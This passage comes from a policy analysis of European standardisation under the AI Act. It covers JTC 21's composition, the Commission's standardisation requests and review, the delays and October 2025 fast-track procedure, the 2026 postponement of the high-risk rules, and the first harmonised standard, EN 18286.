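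The outcome counts against the view that the Commission's control is a formality, but only to a limited extent. When the Commission described its review to the Ombudsman, it had not yet cited any standards for the AI Act, so it was describing a plan and a trial run. On secrecy, the Observatory got encouragement but no right to the documents, because an Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding.

It is unclear whether the Commission will push hard. Hennessy and Mügge (2026), in *European standardization in flux*, find that the Commission has a range of robust tactics for influencing standards organisations, but using them might damage the integrity and legitimacy of European standardisation.

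### Who sits on JTC 21

The complaint also alleged that large technology companies dominated the committee. The Observatory had published figures in its January 2025 report, *Bias baked in*, which the article *Big tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* summarises. The Commission answered with the results of the committee's own questionnaire.

| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21's questionnaire |
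|---|---|---|
| Date | Report of January 2025 | Launched in March 2025 |
| Method | Outsiders sorted 143 members by the interests they represent | The committee's Inclusiveness task group surveyed the experts |
| Result | 55% companies and consultancies, 16% academia, 9% civil society | Civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half |

These results may be consistent, because the Observatory counts consultants with companies, while the questionnaire has a category for independents. A self-employed consultant could be counted in either group. By the Observatory's count, 64 or 65 of the 143 members are neither corporate nor consultants. Moving seven or eight consultants into the independent group would produce the Commission's majority.

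Each side's choice of categories also favours its case. Adding public authorities and independents to civil society produces a reassuring total, but it hides how few members might be there to speak for the people AI systems affect. The Observatory's 9% is more informative on that point, but it relies on outsiders' classification of members whose affiliations the committee doesn't publish. The Commission applied the questionnaire's results to all the experts without saying how many had answered, and the full results are on the committee's password-protected platform. Publishing the members' affiliations would resolve most of these problems.

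Headcounts are a poor measure of influence, because the national standards bodies, not the individual experts, cast the final vote on a European standard. Some of the groups that the EU funds to represent wider interests also have important positions within the committee. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the Inclusiveness task group, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. Equinet, the network of national equality bodies, also takes part and presumably brings expertise on discrimination.

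Gornet and Maxwell, following an earlier scholar, overstate a reasonable complaint when they write that the people affected by AI have no role in standardisation. Some of those people have representatives, though not many, and not always the obvious ones. Small Business Standards also represents companies, though smaller ones.

Money is part of the explanation. The Commission gives ANEC about €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation €366,000 for standardisation work on every subject, from toys to AI. Its June 2025 evaluation of Regulation 1025/2012 found that EU funding mostly offset these organisations' costs, but that they still struggled with the length of the process, the expense of taking part and a lack of skills. The regulation provides for groups that represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and social interests such as workers' rights, but it has no separate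 category for fundamental rights.

Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, a discussion paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, proposed amending the regulation to widen those categories, offering more grants to individuals, and creating a central hub to support civil society. She based this on interviews with a small number of committee members and civil society groups. She thought participation would bring in more viewpoints but was unlikely to provide "the political and legal guidance needed to interpret essential requirements".

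She explains why by comparing the AI Act with EU law on watercraft, which sets the maximum noise level in decibels, so legislators have already made the political choice when the engineers start work. The AI Act has no such figure for bias. If equality lawyers held half the seats on JTC 21, the committee would probably write a better standard, but it would still have to guess how much disadvantage the legislators were prepared to accept, or leave that to the provider.

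## The AI Act standards from the 2023 request to December 2026

CEN and CENELEC founded JTC 21 in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act and three years before the Act became law. The Commission also sent its first request before the Act was final, so that companies would have standards to follow once the high-risk rules applied. Those rules were due to apply to recruitment and most other high-risk uses in August 2026. By then CEN and CENELEC had published only one of the standards in support of the Act, and the EU had postponed the rules.

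### What the requests say about rights expertise

The Commission circulated a first version for comment in December 2022. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022) would have required CEN and CENELEC to "gather relevant expertise in the area of fundamental rights" and provide evidence of this in their reports. The duty is back in the request now in force, though in a less prominent place. Gornet and Maxwell quote the phrase from what they call a previous version of the request, which gives the impression that the Commission later dropped it.

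| Version | Deadline for the standards | Duties concerning fundamental rights |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, December 2022 | 31 January 2025 | Gather rights expertise and give evidence of it in reports |
| Request, May 2023 | 30 April 2025 | In the articles: ensure that the standards comply with EU law on rights and data protection, and report how |
| Request, June 2025 | 31 August 2025 | In the articles: the same reporting duty. In the annex: gather expertise on rights and data protection |

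The middle row comes from the articles of the European Commission's *Durchführungsbeschluss der Kommission vom 22.5.2023 über einen Normungsauftrag* (2023), the German text of the first final request. *Igniting the Path to Trustworthy AI*, a summary by the law firm CMS, also lists rights expertise among that request's requirements, but its wording is close to the draft's and may come from the draft.

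A duty to comply with rights law is harder to check than a duty to gather expertise, though it sounds stricter. Anyone can find out whether a committee has consulted equality lawyers, but whether its draft on bias complies with the Charter of Fundamental Rights is a legal question. A committee of engineers could conclude in good faith that the draft complies and be wrong. Ho-Dac (2023), in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, had already complained that the proposed Act and the draft request linked standards to fundamental rights without any guidance on how the two relate.

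In 2026 the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) signed a memorandum of understanding with CEN and CENELEC to give JTC 21 some of the expertise it lacked, by sharing FRA's research and legal knowledge. By then, about three years after the first request, the committee had already drafted much of its material. Gornet and Maxwell would probably welcome the agreement but not be satisfied by it, because they think expertise alone doesn't give a private committee the legitimacy to write rules about rights.

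### Missed deadlines and the February 2025 review

In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC told the European Commission that the work was significantly delayed. The Commission accepted that the subjects were technically complex and new, and decided to set another deadline. It had a draft of the revised request by 14 January 2025 but adopted the final version only on 23 June, almost two months after the old deadline. The new deadline, 31 August, gave the committee ten weeks, and CEN and CENELEC missed it as well.

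The size of the project probably contributed to the delay. *Making digital regulation work*, a March 2025 article drawing on interviews with 23 European AI providers, counted about 35 standards under consideration, including some that the main standards would only partly refer to. The Commission had already criticised that number. According to the article, companies would need 6 to 12 months to implement a single standard, so most of them could not have been ready by August 2026 even if the committee had finished at the end of 2025.

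In February 2025 the Commission reviewed all the drafts in the trial run it later described to the Ombudsman. The main faults it found concerned the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. It did not say whether the requirements were too general or too detailed, but too general seems more likely, since Gornet's interviews suggest that the drafters avoid hard choices by writing in general terms.

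If the standard on risk management refers to one on data, which refers to a third on bias, the company with the ranking program may struggle to work out which clauses it has to follow to get the presumption of conformity. In the June 2025 request, the European Commission told the drafters to avoid such chains, and not to present a standard as covering requirements that it leaves to another. JTC 21 is also preparing an overview of the standards, which StandICT.eu's *prCEN/CLC/TR 18347 Overview and architecture of standards* describes as purely informative. Following it will not bring a presumption of conformity.

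### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

Adopting an existing international standard would have saved time. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, and ISO and IEC published a standard on AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023. Gornet and Maxwell wrote that ISO and IEC standards were likely to become harmonised standards.

The European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 over its aims as well as its concept of risk. In the AI Act, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. ISO's management standards define it more broadly, as the effect of uncertainty. A recruitment company applying the broader definition might list losing a big customer as a risk of its ranking program and treat that as seriously as unfairly rejecting applicants.

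ISO/IEC 42001 also omits some of what Article 17 requires. In a July 2026 webinar, BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared the two point by point and found nothing in the standard on a strategy for complying with the Act, reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities. The standard covers data management, but through controls that a company can select or leave out.

Gornet and Maxwell's expectation has therefore failed in the clearest case so far. They mentioned the exception for international standards that can't meet the Commission's request, but gave it little weight. The Commission has since made the exception more important. It still says it prefers international standards where they fit the Act, but under its 2025 request the drafters may use one only if they can ensure that it is compatible with the Act's purpose and approach. This reduces the influence of ISO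 and IEC over the European standards, but JTC 21 had to write its own quality management standard, which probably added to the delay.

### The October 2025 shortcut

At a joint meeting on 14 to 16 October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the package changed the procedure in two ways.

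JTC 21 was to form a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups that normally write the text would then receive the drafts for information and final comments. The boards also decided that a standard could skip the formal vote if the vote at the end of the public enquiry was positive. Normally the committee can revise a draft after the enquiry, before the national standards bodies vote on the final text. When the formal vote is skipped, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard straight away and address the enquiry comments in the next version, which JTC 21 starts preparing immediately.

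One objection is that a small group is likely to be less balanced than the committee. In Gornet's interviews, experts from large companies often worked in teams, while academics and people from civil society struggled to find the time and money to take part. If the boards choose from people who are already active, they will tend to choose those whose employers pay for them to take part. CEN and CENELEC reply that the small group only consolidates existing drafts, that the working groups still see each draft, and that they consulted the EU-funded organisations that represent wider interests.

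This is a reasonable answer as long as the remaining work is technical. Much of the work on the quality management standard may have been technical, but in requirements on bias, the choice of wording can easily affect how much discretion the provider gets.

The shorter enquiry procedure is more troubling because comments made during the enquiry can usually influence only the next edition of a standard. Suppose an equality body points out that a draft on bias lets companies check sex and race separately, so they could miss a disadvantage for Black women. Even if everyone agrees, the published standard will still contain the gap if the national bodies have voted in favour. The Commission could refuse to cite the standard, or cite it with a restriction, but if it cites the standard in full, companies can rely on the flawed version until a better one replaces it.

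CEN and CENELEC defend the package as temporary and say that the enquiry remains open to everyone. That is true, but the objection is about what happens to the comments.

### The postponement, and the rules the Commission did not write

A month later, on 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed to amend the Act. The European Parliament and the Council adopted the amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, on 8 July 2026. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply to recruitment. In papers from shortly before the adoption, the Council of the EU (2026) gave the "delayed preparation of standards" as one of the reasons for the amendment.

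Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the rules for the uses in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The rules for AI in products already covered by EU product law were postponed by a year, to August 2028. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system was not postponed.

The delay is good evidence for Gornet and Maxwell's claim that harmonised standards are voluntary mostly in theory. Providers could always have complied with the Act in their own way, yet legislators treated the lack of standards as one reason to postpone binding law. The evidence isn't conclusive, because there were other reasons for the delay, and a company that would welcome a standard may still be able to comply without one.

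The Commission could also have tried to fill the gap with common specifications. The condition about missed deadlines was met by September 2025. The other condition was less certain, since the Commission may not adopt common specifications if it expects to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable period. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission wrote that it was not planning them "at this stage". It valued a process that reflects the state of the art and a consensus between industry and society, and wanted to keep supporting JTC 21. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

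In the meantime, the Commission was considering issuing guidance, which would help providers understand the Act but would not bring a presumption of conformity. Guidance would also leave the hardest choices unresolved. To write its own rules on bias, the Commission would have had to decide in public how much detail to impose and on whom, with the same small staff that reviews the drafts. Waiting for the committee was easier, and not unreasonable given how many of the problems are technical. But as a result, the EU delayed protection for job applicants by 16 months without using the one tool the Act provides for late standards.

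### EN 18286, the first standard

The first result was EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems for providers. It was also the first of the standards to reach public enquiry, on 30 October 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert reports that the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Commission announced the citation five days later, according to the Ingenieros.es article *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

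CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes a standard for organisations in any sector that provide AI systems. The standard contains requirements and guidance for setting up, implementing and maintaining a quality management system. Article 17 requires the quality management system to include procedures for designing and testing each AI system, managing data, monitoring its performance after sale, reporting serious incidents and dealing with authorities. BSI presents EN 18286 as a map of these duties that companies can use alongside ISO/IEC 42001.

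The recruitment company can therefore organise its work according to EN 18286 and point to the citation if an authority questions its quality management. It is not entirely clear that the presumption of conformity covers quality management, because the 2025 request describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, and quality management is in Article 17. The Commission evidently thinks the presumption can extend to Article 17, since it assessed ISO/IEC 42001 for that purpose.

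The presumption does not cover the ranking program itself. A company can have excellent testing procedures and still sell a program that ranks older applicants last. Makers of biometric systems also can't avoid a notified body by using EN 18286 alone, because they would need standards for the requirements on the system, such as data quality and accuracy.

CEN-CENELEC's announcement, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), which includes the views of the consumer organisation ANEC, is more optimistic. It promises consumers "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI". Better procedures may well provide these, but a quality management standard cannot guarantee them. The promise is an early example of the misunderstanding that Gornet and Maxwell predicted for the CE mark.

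By early December 2026, EN 18286 had been cited in the Official Journal, but the standards on risk management and bias had not, as far as public announcements show. The target for finishing them is the end of the month. EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to citation. If the others were finished in December and took equally long, companies would have about eight months to apply them before the rules take effect. Applying one standard is estimated to take 6 to 12 months, so that would be barely enough for one and tight for several at once. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission would probably have to extend or replace it if the standards were delayed further.

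### Will the rights-related standards set thresholds?

EN 18286 is the kind of standard that Gornet and Maxwell recommend, because it covers a company's internal procedures and doesn't set a tolerable level of unfairness. It also counts against their statement that harmonised standards will always aim to set thresholds because of their legal effects. But quality management is an easy case, since Article 17 itself requires procedures. Risk management and bias are better tests, because the committee has to address the system's effects on people.

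The public record doesn't settle whether the drafts on those two subjects contain numerical limits, since outsiders normally can't see a draft before the enquiry. What the Commission has asked for gives some evidence for both answers.

The checklist for the Commission's review requires reproducible tests and standards clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. The easiest way to meet both criteria is to set a numerical threshold. Two assessors who test the same program on the same data will reach the same verdict if the standard allows shortlisting rates for men and women to differ by at most five percentage points, but they may not if it requires the difference to be "appropriate". The Commission also wants standards to avoid interpreting the law. For bias, this is almost impossible to combine with the other criteria, because a committee can't remove the discretion from a vague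 legal requirement without interpreting it.

The 2025 request comes even closer to asking for thresholds on accuracy. The drafters must provide, where justified, ways to measure accuracy "against suitably defined levels" for particular kinds of system. The Commission sensibly defines accuracy as the ability to perform the intended task. ICCL had pressed for this, pointing out that a cancer test can have high statistical accuracy and still miss a dangerous number of cases.

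Other parts of the request fit Gornet and Maxwell's advice much better. The European Commission accepts specifications based on processes or methods. It recognises that a general standard can't consider every intended purpose, and asks for a range of technical options for the manufacturer to choose from, with guidance on choosing. It also allows specifications for particular sectors, which leaves room for the use-specific standards that Gornet now proposes.

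Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined in advance and that suit the intended purpose. Providers therefore need thresholds, but a standard doesn't have to set them. As a compromise, it could require the recruitment company to state the largest gap in shortlisting rates it will accept, explain why, and run a test that an assessor can repeat. This seems the most likely outcome for both risk management and bias, because the committee wouldn't have to make the choice its members have been avoiding.

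A draft standard that lets each company set its own limit would only partly satisfy the checklist. An assessor could verify that a company had set a limit and stayed within it, but one company might choose five percentage points and a competitor fifteen, and both could document their compliance equally well. If the Commission considers that choice arbitrary, it will have to send the draft back and ask for a number, or at least for rules on how to choose one.
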